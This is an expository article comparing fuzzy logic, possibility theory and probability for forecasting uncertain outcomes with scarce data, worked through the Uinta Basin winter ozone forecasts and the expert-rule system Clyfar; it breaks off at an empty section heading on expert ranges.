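# Fuzzy Logic, Possibility Theory or Probability: Estimating Uncertainty Without Training Data

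## Uncertainty without data: the problem and the basic concepts

Fuzzy logic, possibility theory and probability theory are three mathematical ways of handling imprecise or incomplete information. All three assign numbers between 0 and 1 to statements, but the numbers mean different things. In fuzzy logic, the number measures how well a word fits a thing; in possibility theory, how far present knowledge leaves an outcome open; and in probability theory, how often an outcome occurs or how strongly someone believes that it will. Probability is the oldest of the three and by far the most widely used. Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 and built a theory of possibility on them in 1978. The three are the most direct alternatives to one another when someone must estimate an uncertain outcome with few or no past cases to count.

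The Uinta Basin, a high valley in northeastern Utah, is such a place. Ozone builds up there in winter when snow covers the ground and a temperature inversion, in which warm air lies over a shallow layer of cold air, traps emissions from the local oil and gas industry near the surface. The snow reflects sunlight back into the cold air, which speeds up the reactions that form ozone. The federal limit for ozone is 70 parts per billion, averaged over eight hours. Utah State University's Bingham Research Center sends forecasts to residents and to more than 100 oil and gas operators. Suppose that on a Friday in January, one of its forecasters has to state how likely ozone is to exceed the limit the next week.

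The record in *2025 Technical Report* (Lyman, Jones and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 winters, and in 7 of them the fourth-highest daily reading at the worst station was over the limit. That is 47%, but with so few winters a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 73%. Only one of the last six winters was over, which gives 17% and an interval from under 1% to 64%. It isn't clear which part of the record the forecaster should use, because the Basin has changed. *Uinta Basin Air Quality* (Bingham Research Center, 2026) attributes the improvement to lower emissions, not to more favorable weather. Individual days add less information than their number suggests, because days within one long inversion are hardly separate cases. The worst-hit station had 41 days over the limit in the winter of 2012–13 and 39 in 2022–23, but only 2 in 2024–25.

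The Center has already tried numerical prediction from such records. John Lawson's *Quantitative Winter Ozone Forecasts* reports that the Center's earlier methods matched the historical data well but did poorly in real time, so it resorted to forecasts in words for its alerts. Lawson has since built a system that uses rules written by experts.

### What "no training data" can mean

Outcome data are records of past cases where both the inputs and the true result are known. They become training data when someone fits a model to them. People say they have no such data in at least three different situations.

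Sometimes a forecaster has no recorded outcomes from which to calculate a frequency. For example, a valley where drilling begins next year has no ozone records. The forecaster can reason from the chemistry or use records from a similar valley, but may otherwise default to a probability of 50%.

More often, a few outcomes are available, as in the Uinta Basin. They allow only an imprecise estimate of frequency, which improves slowly. Lawson and Lyman (2024), in *A Preliminary Fuzzy Inference System for Predicting Atmospheric Ozone*, give the example of a snowfall heavy enough to occur in only one winter out of five. Twenty more years of observation would add about four cases.

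Inputs can also be plentiful while the true values are missing. A weather model with a fine grid will produce a wind for every canyon in the Basin, but there are too few instruments to check most of those winds. Lawson and Lyman call running such models "unfalsifiable" for this reason, and critics of fuzzy methods make the same objection to fuzzy estimates. The problem is less severe for snow depth. According to Utah State University's *Snow Cover Data Collection*, stations on the Basin floor are far apart and report once a day, and 11% of the network has gone inactive since 2018.

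An expert's rules might help in any of these situations, but testing them is harder in some than in others. If outcomes are merely rare, enough will eventually accumulate to test the rules. But if nobody measures the truth, the forecaster can't learn how good the forecasts are by making more of them.

### Vague words and unknown facts

"Is 9 cm of snow deep?" is hard to answer with a plain yes or no because the word "deep" has no sharp boundary, even though we know the depth. This is usually called vagueness. "Will it snow on Tuesday?" is worded clearly enough, but we don't know whether it will snow, which is usually called uncertainty.

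A practical way to tell vagueness from uncertainty about facts is to ask whether more evidence would help. In *Responses to "An AI View of the Treatment of Uncertainty"*, a set of commentaries by Clark, Baldwin and colleagues on a 1988 survey, Jim Baldwin gives the example of a criminal trial. If the law defines the crime well, the right evidence would settle whether the accused is guilty, but if the definition is poor, the court could have all the evidence and still not know what to call the act. Baldwin uses probability for missing evidence and fuzzy sets for incomplete definitions. Many real questions involve both. "Will the snow be deep next week?" contains the vague word "deep" and also depends on how much snow there will be, which is unknown.

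Uncertainty about facts can come from randomness, which forecasters call aleatoric uncertainty, or from lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty. Lawson (2024) explains the difference in *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability*: better observations and models reduce the lack of knowledge, while the randomness remains and forecasters can only allow for it. In a forecast of next week's ozone, the chaotic growth of small weather disturbances is mostly randomness, and the unmeasured snow between two stations is lack of knowledge.

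A single probability does not show whether it is based on evidence or on a lack of it. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (Lawson, 2026) compares a statistician who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads after a hundred flips with a pundit who gives 50:50 for a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Both state the same probability, but only the statistician has evidence for it. Much of the dispute is about whether this is a defect of probability itself or only of forecasts that give just one number.

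### Fuzzy sets and membership degrees

*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) deals with vagueness. Zadeh informally described a fuzzy set as "a class with unsharp boundaries". A fuzzy set *A* has a membership function that assigns each object *x* a number from 0 to 1, called its membership degree in *A*. An ordinary set, which either contains an object or doesn't, is the special case in which only the degrees 0 and 1 occur. Zadeh's example is the class of numbers much greater than 1, in which 5 might have degree 0.01, 10 degree 0.2, 100 degree 0.95 and 500 degree 1.

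In Lawson's ozone example, 9.3 cm of snow is "deep" to degree 0.38. This is not a 38% chance, because the snow has been measured and its depth is known. In 1965, Zadeh called the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature".

It is harder to say what the 0.38 does mean. Zadeh called such a function precise but subjective, because whoever draws the curve decides its values. In Baldwin's more concrete interpretation, a group of people vote yes or no, with no abstentions, on whether 9.3 cm counts as deep, and the membership degree is the share of yes votes. This gives the number a meaning one could check, but it also makes the membership degree a kind of frequency, which describes how people use a word.

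### Possibility and necessity

Thirteen years later, Zadeh (1978) used degrees of membership to describe uncertainty about unknown facts. *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* starts from the sentence "John is young". Suppose the age 28 belongs to "young" to degree 0.7. If the sentence is all one knows about John, Zadeh proposes that 0.7 is also the degree to which it is possible that John is 28. The number that measured how well "young" fits a known age now measures how possible that age is when John's actual age is unknown. Zadeh presents this step as a postulate and doesn't derive it.

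A possibility distribution π gives each outcome a degree of possibility, from 0 for an outcome that is ruled out to 1 for one that nothing counts against. The degrees need not add up to 1, and they can differ widely from probabilities. Zadeh's example is the number of eggs that a man called Hans eats for breakfast. Hans could easily eat three, so three eggs have possibility 1, but he seldom does, so their probability is 0.1.

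An event can cover several outcomes, and two formulas extend the distribution to events. The possibility of an event *A* is the highest possibility among its outcomes. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of the opposite event:

Π(*A*) = max π(ω) over the outcomes ω in *A*

N(*A*) = 1 − Π(not *A*)

Necessity thus measures how firmly present knowledge rules out every alternative to *A*. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed Zadeh's proposal into a full theory in the 1980s, with this pair of measures at its core. The idea of grading possibility is older. From the 1940s the English economist G. L. S. Shackle described expectations by their "potential surprise", the degree to which a person would be surprised if something happened, which amounts to a degree of impossibility.

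An invented forecast for the Basin has three outcomes for next week's highest ozone reading: low, raised, and over the limit. The forecaster expects snow and a weak inversion and assigns π(low) = 0.4, π(raised) = 1 and π(over) = 0.7.

| Event | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 1 − max(1, 0.7) = 0 |
| Raised | 1 | 1 − max(0.4, 0.7) = 0.3 |
| Over the limit | 0.7 | 1 − max(0.4, 1) = 0 |
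| Low or raised | max(0.4, 1) = 1 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| Raised or over the limit | max(1, 0.7) = 1 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

So a reading over the limit is fairly possible but not at all necessary, while ozone above the low level is fully possible and necessary to degree 0.6. A forecaster who knew nothing would give all three outcomes possibility 1, so each would have necessity 0. The possibility of 0.7 means that a reading over the limit is fairly compatible with the evidence, not that such weeks end over the limit seven times in ten. Lawson makes the same point about a storm category with possibility 0.7. Possibility theorists do relate these values to probability, by treating possibility as an upper bound on it and necessity as a lower bound.

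The arithmetic assumes that at least one outcome has possibility 1. Halving every number in the example, to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.35, gives "raised or over the limit" a possibility of 0.5 but a necessity of 0.8, so the lower measure exceeds the upper. A distribution whose peak is below 1 is called subnormal. Classical possibility theory does not allow subnormal distributions, but expert rules produce them whenever no rule fully fits the present conditions.

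### Two readings of probability

Lawson's 2024 paper lists the need for a long record of rare events as a drawback of probabilities. Probabilities do need such a record if they are frequencies, where a frequency is the share of similar cases in which the event occurs. A frequency cannot be estimated without data on similar cases.

Many statisticians define probability differently. O'Neill (2014), in *An Exposition of Possibility and Probability*, follows the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and defines the probability of an event as a person's degree of confidence that it will occur. A forecaster always has some degree of confidence, even without records, and can base it on any kind of evidence, including the chemistry of ozone and the look of the pressure chart. Under this definition, it is a mistake to say that there are too few data for a probability. There may be too few for a *good*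 probability, but the same shortage would also be a problem for anyone choosing a possibility.

O'Neill also disagrees with Zadeh about truth. For O'Neill, every meaningful proposition is either true or false, only belief comes in degrees, and an outcome is possible for a person who does not know it to be false. On this view, "the snow is deep" cannot be true to degree 0.38, although O'Neill accepts that graded possibilities can represent upper and lower bounds on probability.

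Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides say which interpretation they mean. They still disagree about whether one number can express both a forecaster's confidence and how little evidence that confidence rests on, and about how anyone would find out that the number was bad.

### Calibration and scoring

There are well-established ways to check probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, of all the weeks given a 20% chance of ending over the limit, about a fifth should do so. The check applies to degrees of belief as well as to frequencies, because it compares the stated probability with what happened, however the number was produced.

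Checking calibration takes many cases. Suppose the forecaster gives 20% to five separate weeks and one of them goes over. If the weeks are independent, that result has probability 0.41 when the true chance is 20%, 0.26 when it is 40%, and 0.20 when it is 5%. Five weeks can therefore hardly separate a good forecaster from one who is wrong by a factor of two or four. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a forecaster who gives the long-run average every week will be calibrated but will never warn anyone.

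Scoring rules compare each forecast with its outcome, and so reward forecasts that are sharp as well as calibrated. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that ozone will pass the limit scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

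The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting a cautious 50% raises it to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without the squaring, reporting 70% would give an expected score of 0.42 and reporting 100% would give 0.30, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating.

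None of this applies directly to the possibility forecast in the table, which gives "over the limit" two numbers, 0.7 and 0. Neither is a probability that could go into the formula. Lawson makes the same point in the 2026 paper and proposes a separate set of measures for possibility forecasts.

### The three positions

Builders of fuzzy rule systems, such as Lawson and Lyman, hold that experts can write down their understanding of how something works as rules, and that the graded output is a usable measure of uncertainty when records are scarce. Possibility theorists, led by Dubois and Prade, hold that uncertainty should be expressed as a pair of numbers when knowledge is poor, because giving a single probability implies more knowledge than anyone has. Probabilists who follow de Finetti answer that a degree of belief needs no records, follows well-understood rules and can be scored.

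Several contributors to the volume by Clark and colleagues wanted to match the method to the kind of uncertainty rather than use one method for all of it. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, writing there on the Bayesian side, granted that probability does not suit everything people call uncertainty. In the same exchange, Zadeh proposed using Bayesian methods where the premises are probabilities stated in precise terms, and fuzzy logic where the wording is imprecise. The ozone forecast is hard to classify this way. Its rules contain vague words like "deep" and "calm", which would call for fuzzy logic, but the gas operators want to know whether a sharply defined reading will pass 70 parts per billion next week.

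## The case for fuzzy rules written by experts

The forecasters at the Bingham Research Center know a good deal about winter ozone that isn't in the form of frequencies. They know that ozone needs snow on the ground and high pressure, that wind disperses it, and that it builds faster in early spring sun than in December sun. Advocates of fuzzy rules argue that experts can express such regularities much more easily in sentences than in probability distributions, so a forecasting system should be built from those sentences.

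Williams (2009), in *Introduction to Fuzzy Logic*, gives an early example. In the early 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know which of its flight service stations handled the most hazardous weather, so it could spare them from budget cuts. Scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research had 15 years of minute-by-minute weather records for each station, but no direct record of hazard. They asked pilots, meteorologists and airline dispatchers which conditions, alone or together, were the most dangerous, and used the answers to compute a score for every station. When the experts read the final report, they all agreed that the worst stations were at the top of the list.

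This is a weak test, because the people who approved the ranking were the same ones whose opinions had gone into it. It shows that rules can reproduce what experts think, but nobody had the data to check whether the experts were right about the danger.

Williams writes that fuzzy systems "do not require training data, models, or conditional probability distributions". The most demanding of these are the conditional probabilities, which in the Uinta Basin would be the chances of each ozone level given each combination of weather conditions. Clyfar, the Center's fuzzy system, sorts snow and wind into two categories each, pressure into three and sunlight into four, which makes 48 combinations. It sorts ozone into four levels. A full table would need three probabilities for each combination, because the fourth follows from the other three. That makes 144 probabilities, while a forecasting season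 has only about 105 days. Statisticians seldom fill such a table cell by cell. A simple regression on the four inputs might need only five coefficients, but statisticians would normally fit them to outcome data, whereas Clyfar's builders wrote six rules.

The technique they used comes from engineering. In 1973 Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian used fuzzy logic to control a steam engine. Commercial controllers for cement kilns followed in 1978, and in 1987 the Japanese city of Sendai opened a subway with fuzzy controllers by Hitachi. Williams rightly counts these among the method's early successes, but they were all control problems. A controller acts, measures the effect and corrects itself a moment later, so a roughly right rule is often good enough. A forecaster who announces Friday's ozone on Monday gets no such correction. The steam engine's controller also only had to produce a setting,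 while the forecaster wants to use the graded output as a statement of uncertainty.

### One inference, step by step

Engineers use two main kinds of fuzzy inference system. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, explains that a Mamdani system has membership functions for both its inputs and its output, while a Sugeno system outputs a single number, usually from a linear formula. A Sugeno system's output therefore can't be read as a range of more and less possible values. Lawson and Lyman chose Mamdani's method for Clyfar simply because they found it more accessible.

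Lawson's 2024 paper works through a reduced version with two inputs and two rules. The first rule is "if the wind is calm and the snow is deep, then ozone is elevated". On the example day, the wind is 1.6 meters per second, which the membership function for "calm" turns into 0.77, and the snow is 9.3 cm deep, which the function for "deep" turns into 0.38.

Joining the two conditions with "and" means taking the smaller of their numbers, so the rule's activation is min(0.77, 0.38) = 0.38. The weaker condition limits the result, so thin snow keeps ozone down however calm the wind is. Critics dispute whether the minimum is a sound way to combine uncertain conditions, but it is the standard choice in a Mamdani system.

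"Elevated ozone" has its own membership function, a curve over the possible ozone readings. The procedure cuts this curve off at 0.38, the degree to which the weather meets the rule's conditions, so the rule can't support any reading more strongly than that. Lawson translates the numbers into adverbs, using "somewhat" for 0.2 to 0.4, and concludes that elevated ozone is somewhat possible.

The 0.38 started as a degree of fit but is now a degree of possibility. Zadeh postulated the same step for John's age, and the rule's arithmetic doesn't justify it.

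Lawson's second rule is "if the wind is breezy, then ozone is at background level". It has one condition, so its activation is simply the degree to which the wind is breezy. Suppose that "breezy" is the exact opposite of "calm", which makes the degree 1 − 0.77 = 0.23. The procedure cuts off the curve for background ozone at 0.23, lays the two cut-off curves over each other and keeps the higher one at each reading. In general, if rule *i* has activation *aᵢ* and its output category has the membership function *μᵢ*, the result at an ozone reading *u* is

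π(*u*) = max over all rules *i* of min(*aᵢ*, *μᵢ*(*u*))

Lawson treats this combined curve as a possibility distribution for ozone.

Many users want numbers in parts per billion (ppb), so the last step, defuzzification, converts the combined curve into specific readings. Lawson finds the readings below which 10%, 50% and 90% of the area under the curve lies. The Center's public graphics label these three readings optimistic, neutral and pessimistic.

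A simplified example replaces the curves with two flat blocks, one for background ozone from 30 to 50 ppb and one for elevated ozone from 60 to 80 ppb. With heights of 0.23 and 0.38, the blocks have areas of 4.6 and 7.6, for a total of 12.2. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of that area are 35, 64 and 77 ppb. The older method, which the first version of Clyfar used, takes the area's center of gravity instead. Here that is 59 ppb, which falls in the gap between the blocks, where neither rule supports it. The three percentiles at least show that the forecast is spread out.

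The percentiles can mislead in other ways. Halving both activations, to 0.115 and 0.19, leaves all three unchanged, although the weather now fits the rules only half as well. Widening the "elevated" block to span 60 to 90 ppb raises the highest percentile from 77 to 86 ppb, even though the weather is the same. The 90th percentile marks off 90% of an area, which doesn't guarantee that ozone will stay below that value on nine days out of ten. Anyone reading it that way has to check it against outcomes.

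### Clyfar

Clyfar follows the same procedure with more inputs. As of 2025, according to Lyman and colleagues, it takes in 31 weather scenarios four times a day from the Global Ensemble Forecast System, which the US weather agency NOAA runs. The scenarios are separate simulations of the same coming days, and the differences between them indicate how uncertain the weather is. For each scenario and each day up to 15 days ahead, Clyfar reduces snow, pressure, wind and sunlight to one value each for the whole Basin, then applies its rules. It uses single values because nobody could check finer ones against measurements.

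Lawson and Lyman published the first set of six in 2024:

| Rule | Conditions | Ozone level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible snow, or low pressure, or breezy wind | Background |
| 2 | Sufficient snow, high pressure, calm wind, spring sun | Extreme |
| 3 | Sufficient snow, high pressure, calm wind, winter sun | Elevated |
| 4 | Sufficient snow, high pressure, calm wind, midwinter or summer sun | Moderate |
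| 5 | Sufficient snow, average pressure, calm wind, winter or spring sun | Elevated |
| 6 | Sufficient snow, average pressure, calm wind, midwinter or summer sun | Moderate |

The seasons stand for amounts of sunlight, so a clear day in late spring can count partly as "summer". Ozone peaks under the spring sun because weaker light produces less of it, while stronger light melts the snow and stirs the cold air until the trapped layer breaks up. Advocates have this kind of knowledge in mind. A straight-line regression would miss ozone's rise and fall unless someone who knew the chemistry built it into the model.

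Experts picked these rules by hand. Other builders generate rules mechanically. *Ontology-Based Knowledge Modeling and Uncertainty-Aware Outdoor Air Quality Assessment* (2026), for example, describes an air-quality system with rules for all feasible combinations of its descriptive words. That system also replaces each membership degree with an interval, such as 0.3 to 0.5 instead of 0.38, to allow for noisy sensors and disagreement about what a word means. Writing out every combination soon becomes laborious as inputs are added. A fifth input with three categories would take Clyfar from 48 combinations to 144, so Lawson and Lyman kept to four.

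One of their test cases is a day close to the tipping point, with 10 cm of snow, a pressure of 1,040 hectopascals, a wind of 1.5 m/s and sunlight of 500 watts per square meter. The curves that they list give these membership degrees:

| Input | Membership degrees |
|---|---|
| Snow | Negligible 0.11, sufficient 0.50 |
| Pressure | Low 0.00, average 0.39, high 0.08 |
| Wind | Calm 0.95, breezy 0.05 |
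| Sunlight | Midwinter 0.00, winter 0.88, spring 0.32, summer 0.00 |

Rule 5 has the highest activation, min(0.50, 0.39, 0.95, 0.88) = 0.39, so elevated ozone is possible to degree 0.39. Rule 1 joins its conditions with "or", so it takes the maximum and gives background ozone a possibility of 0.11. Rule 2 gives extreme ozone 0.08. Moderate ozone has a possibility near zero, although it lies between background and elevated. Lawson and Lyman call that result counterintuitive and attribute it to the rules.

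Clyfar reports three quantities for such a day. Possibility is the number for each category, here 0.39 for elevated ozone. Ignorance is the distance between the highest possibility and 1, here 1 − 0.39 = 0.61. The third, conditional necessity, replaces the ordinary necessity, which gives incoherent results when no outcome reaches 1. Lawson's 2026 paper defines it for an event *A* as

*N*c(*A*) = 1 − (highest possibility outside *A*) / (highest possibility of all)

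For elevated ozone, the conditional necessity is 1 − 0.11/0.39 = 0.72. Elevated ozone clearly leads the other categories, but none of them has much support from the rules. A user needs both facts, because conditional necessity alone doesn't show whether the leading category has a possibility of 0.39 or 1. If two categories tie for the lead, both have a conditional necessity of 0. Lawson gives the example of a storm forecast in which two risk levels each have a possibility of 0.5, which leaves an ignorance of 0.5.

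Lyman and colleagues expect the three numbers to be most useful to cautious users. If extreme ozone is plausible a week ahead, an operator may want to prepare even though nobody can put a precise probability on it. But the "elevated" category covers roughly 60 to 80 ppb, with the federal limit of 70 in the middle, so an operator can't tell from a high possibility of elevated ozone whether to expect levels above or below the limit.

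Clyfar also produces an ordinary probability by counting scenarios. If 22 of the 31 weather scenarios lead to elevated ozone, Lyman and colleagues report a 71% probability of exceeding 60 ppb. This figure reflects only the disagreement among the scenarios. All 31 use the same six rules, so an error in a rule affects every scenario, and the 71% doesn't account for it. The possibility values depend on how well the weather fits the rules, and neither they nor the probability cover all of the uncertainty.

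Lyman, Lawson and colleagues report in *Stakeholder Engagement Resources* that two versions of Clyfar are running side by side for the winter of 2026–27. Both serve as guidance for a human forecaster, who still writes the alerts and emails text outlooks to about 200 subscribers.

### The claimed advantages

Transparency is the advantage that Clyfar's builders stress most, because they want forecasters to know when to trust the system. It also helped the developers when Clyfar overestimated the snow in the winter of 2024–25. They looked at the values going into "sufficient snow" and soon found a programming error that gave a high weight to land above 2,500 meters on the Basin's rim, where snow can lie without affecting ozone on the floor. Transparency also let a journal reviewer of Lawson and Lyman's paper see which four inputs the system had and argue that it also needed the ground temperature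 or, better, the difference in temperature between two heights.

Clyfar's six rules also take almost no computing. A simulation of the Basin's shallow cold pools, by contrast, needs a grid finer than 1 km, and Lawson estimates that halving the grid spacing from 2 km to 1 km multiplies the computing by about eight. The Center doesn't have the resources to run dozens of such simulations several times a day. But the rules depend on NOAA's weather scenarios, so Clyfar will miss the ozone if those scenarios miss the snow, as they did in late January 2025.

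A third claim is that small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the output. With a strict threshold at 10 cm, a day with 9.9 cm of snow would count as having no useful snow and a day with 10.1 cm as having plenty. Clyfar's curve for "sufficient" passes smoothly through 0.5 at that depth. It is still fairly steep. Volunteer stations in the Basin report snow to the nearest inch, and one inch more than 10 cm raises the degree from 0.50 to 0.85. The smoothness also isn't special to fuzzy logic. The formula for that curve,

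*μ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*c*(*x* − *b*))),

where *b* is the midpoint and *c* sets the steepness, is the one that statisticians use in logistic regression to turn a measurement into a probability.

Williams adds that fuzzy systems tolerate missing data, because the other rules still work when one input fails. That is true of systems with many overlapping rules, but five of Clyfar's six rules need all four inputs, so losing one sensor would disable most of its rules. Williams also lists keeping output within reasonable limits as a strength of fuzzy systems. But in the first version of Clyfar, the center-of-gravity method could never forecast above 95 ppb, the middle of the "extreme" curve, however bad the conditions were.

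The most distinctive claim is that the system gives an explicit signal when its rules don't apply. Lawson and Lyman tested this with an impossible day that combined 8.3 cm of snow, very high pressure, calm wind and midsummer sunlight. The system assigned low possibilities to all the ozone categories. They welcomed this result as a sign of substantial ignorance and considered it preferable to a single confident number.

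Their own curves suggest that the ignorance comes from the snow depth, not the sunlight. The listed parameters give background ozone a possibility of 0.29 and moderate ozone 0.23, which leaves an ignorance of 0.71. These values arise because a snow depth of 8.3 cm falls between the two snow categories, "negligible" to degree 0.29 and "sufficient" to degree 0.23. On an ordinary winter day, the same depth, pressure and wind would give the same ignorance. With 25 cm of snow under the midsummer sun, which is even less plausible, Rule 4 applies almost fully, so moderate ozone gets a possibility of 0.92 and the ignorance falls to 0.08.

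The day near the tipping point shows the same thing. Its possibilities were low because a pressure of 1,040 hectopascals fits neither "average" nor "high" very well. Lawson and Lyman read them as a sign that the system has too few rules, yet the six rules cover all 48 combinations of weather if every category is treated as a plain yes or no. So in this version the ignorance number mostly reflects inputs that fall between two categories. It can help identify days that the experts' categories fit poorly, but it doesn't warn of conditions the experts never thought about. Later versions, which have different curves, may do better, but a builder would have to test them.

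### How much outcome data went into the rules

Williams's claim that no training data are required is true in a narrow sense. No algorithm fitted Clyfar to past cases, and someone could write its rules and draw its curves without any ozone readings. However, its builders did use ozone readings.

Lawson and Lyman had 20 years of data for the region. They chose the inputs by inspecting the archive, and looked at plots of ozone against each input to find where ozone's behavior changed. Based on the observations, they set the curves for "calm" and "breezy" to cross at a wind speed of about 2.5 m/s, then adjusted them slightly during testing. The rules also come partly from data, because the earlier research on the Basin that Lawson and Lyman cite for the experts' knowledge includes two statistical analyses of past ozone episodes.

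The curves have changed since the first version. According to Lyman and colleagues, the positions and widths of the transitions come from case studies of past ozone events, which the Center still uses for calibration. In their 2025 account, the curves for "calm" and "breezy" cross at 3 m/s. A wind of that speed was calm to degree 0.18 in the first version and is now calm to degree 0.5, though the ordinary meaning of "calm" probably didn't change in that time. In Clyfar, "calm" in effect means "calm enough for ozone to build up", and how calm that is can only be learned from days when ozone did or didn't build up. Clyfar's membership degrees therefore differ from Baldwin's vote shares, which could come from a survey of English speakers.

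Lawson and Lyman chose the remaining details by judgment, without fitting them to data. They made the snow curves shallower than the wind curves because they were less sure how much snow is sufficient, and they gave the sunlight categories a wide overlap because they were most uncertain about sunlight.

Lawson and Lyman wrote in the 2024 paper that training and testing on the same data was not a concern because they used no machine learning. This is hard to accept, because a person who draws curves to suit one winter's ozone readings and then tests them on that winter has the same problem as an algorithm. The curves may fit chance features of that winter. The system has 30 adjustable numbers, two for each of its 15 curves, and the test covered only the winter of 2021–22, which had two clear spikes in ozone. Lawson and Lyman did warn that one winter was little evidence of long-term performance.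 The reviewer who asked for more inputs made this the main criticism, writing that the Basin has very few high-ozone events and that one episode seemed unrepresentative as a basis for a forecasting model.

Expert rules do reduce the need for data somewhat. The experts supplied the shape of the relationship, including the rise and fall with sunlight and the need for snow, so the record only had to help place the curves. A few episodes can help a lot with that, whereas an algorithm starting from nothing would need hundreds. Williams likewise says that when the experts' understanding is incomplete, builders can use training data to fill in details such as the exact membership functions, as long as the experts have the overall structure right. The Center plans to do this, and Lawson lists tuning Clyfar with machine learning among the tasks for the coming year. However, the shortage of past episodes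 that made expert rules attractive will also limit this tuning.

Clyfar's rules would run from the first day in a valley with no ozone record. But the forecaster would have to borrow the Uinta Basin's curves or guess new ones, and couldn't tell whether the wind there stops being calm at 2.5, 3 or 5 m/s until they had seen whether ozone built up.

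## The case for possibility theory: bounds in place of one number

A forecaster in a valley with no ozone record may know so little that any single probability is mostly a guess. Possibility theorists would instead give a lower and an upper bound on the probability, which are 0 and 1 when the forecaster knows nothing.

### Why ignorance differs from equal probability

Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, illustrate the problem with a horse race. Someone who knows nothing about the race is asked for the probability that horse number 4 will win and, with no reason to lean either way, says 50%. The person gives the same answer, for the same reason, when asked whether any even-numbered horse will win. But horse 4 is even-numbered, so the two answers together imply that the other even-numbered horses have no chance, which is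 a strange conclusion for someone who knows nothing about the race.

The standard answer is to list the horses first and divide the probability equally among them. With eight horses, horse 4 gets 1/8, the even numbers together get 1/2, and the contradiction disappears. The principle of maximum entropy generalizes this by selecting the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. Dubois and Prade accept equal division for dice, which everyone knows to have six faces. They object that experts often can't list all the alternatives or only discover some of them later, and that the probabilities depend on the list. Equal division among Clyfar's four ozone levels would give extreme ozone a probability of 25%. A forecaster who knew just as much about ozone but listed only "extreme" and "not extreme" would give it 50%. If every outcome has possibility 1, extreme ozone has possibility 1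 and necessity 0 on either list.

Quantities on a continuous scale cause similar trouble even when nobody disputes the range. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the new valley's wells will leak between 1 and 100 kilograms of gas an hour. Spreading probability evenly over that range makes a leak above 10 kg an hour 91% likely. But an engineer might prefer a logarithmic scale, on which 10 lies halfway between 1 and 100, and spreading probability evenly over that scale makes the same leak 50% likely. The results differ because if the leak *x* has the density *f*(*x*), its natural logarithm has the density *x* · *f*(*x*), so a density that is constant on one scale varies on the other.

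Possibility distributions have no such factor. The possibility of a leak over 10 kg is the highest possibility of any leak size over 10 kg, and replacing each size by its logarithm doesn't change that maximum. On both scales, the possibility is 1 and the necessity is 0.

Many probabilists would reply that no real forecaster is this ignorant. Someone who has worked on gas wells can say whether a leak over 10 kg is more likely than not, and a statistician can build a distribution from a handful of such judgments. Others choose the distribution by invariance. If the forecast shouldn't depend on whether engineers measure leaks in kilograms or pounds, the density must be proportional to 1/*x*. This density is flat on the logarithmic scale, so the probability that a leak exceeds 10 kg is 50%. Maximum entropy helps less here, because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the scale. Its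 users must first decide on which scale a flat density counts as neutral, which is the question they wanted the method to settle.

Asking an expert is good advice when someone has the knowledge, but it replaces the ignorance instead of describing it. Invariance determines a distribution only where a real symmetry exists, such as a change of units, and no symmetry fixes the chance that next week's ozone will pass 70 ppb. So Dubois and Prade seem right that no single distribution can represent knowing nothing. Their alternative, which assigns possibility 1 to every value, holds under every change of scale, but it does so by committing the forecaster to almost nothing. Even then, someone had to supply the range's limits of 1 and 100.

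Dubois and Prade also argue that entropy measures how unsure someone is about the next outcome, not how much evidence lies behind that uncertainty, so it is the same for an untested coin as for a well-tested fair one. They grant that the maximum entropy principle may be useful for making decisions, but not for describing what someone knows.

### One possibility distribution, many probability distributions

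Dubois and Prade, in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications*, connect the two theories by treating a possibility distribution as shorthand for a set of probability distributions. The set contains every probability distribution P that satisfies

N(*A*) ≤ P(*A*) ≤ Π(*A*) for every event *A*

The invented forecast for the Basin gave low ozone a possibility of 0.4, raised ozone 1 and a reading over the limit 0.7. Its set includes probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50% for the three outcomes but excludes 40%, 20% and 40%, because raised ozone has necessity 0.3 and so must have a probability of at least 30%. For each bound, the set contains a distribution that reaches it. For example, probabilities of 0%, 30% and 70% give a reading over the limit its upper bound of 0.7, and 0%, 100% and 0% give it its lower bound of 0. If all three outcomes have possibility 1, the set contains every distribution over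 them, and equal probabilities are only one of these.

An expert can supply a possibility distribution by naming a few intervals, each inside the next, and a level of confidence in each. Suppose an expert is at least 40% sure that next week's highest reading will fall between 55 and 65 ppb, at least 80% sure of 45 to 80, and certain of 40 to 100. The possibility of a reading is 1 minus the confidence in the largest interval that excludes it. A reading of 60 lies in all three intervals, so its possibility is 1. A reading of 70 lies outside only the narrowest, so its possibility is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A reading of 90 lies outside the first two, so its possibility is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. This last value is an upper probability, because someone who is at least 80% sure of 45 to 80 can give at most 20% to everything outside that interval.

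We can also express the same judgments as weights of 0.4 on the narrowest interval, 0.4 on the middle one and 0.2 on the widest. Each weight is the probability that the expert knows only that the reading lies somewhere in that interval.

### An expert's range and best guess

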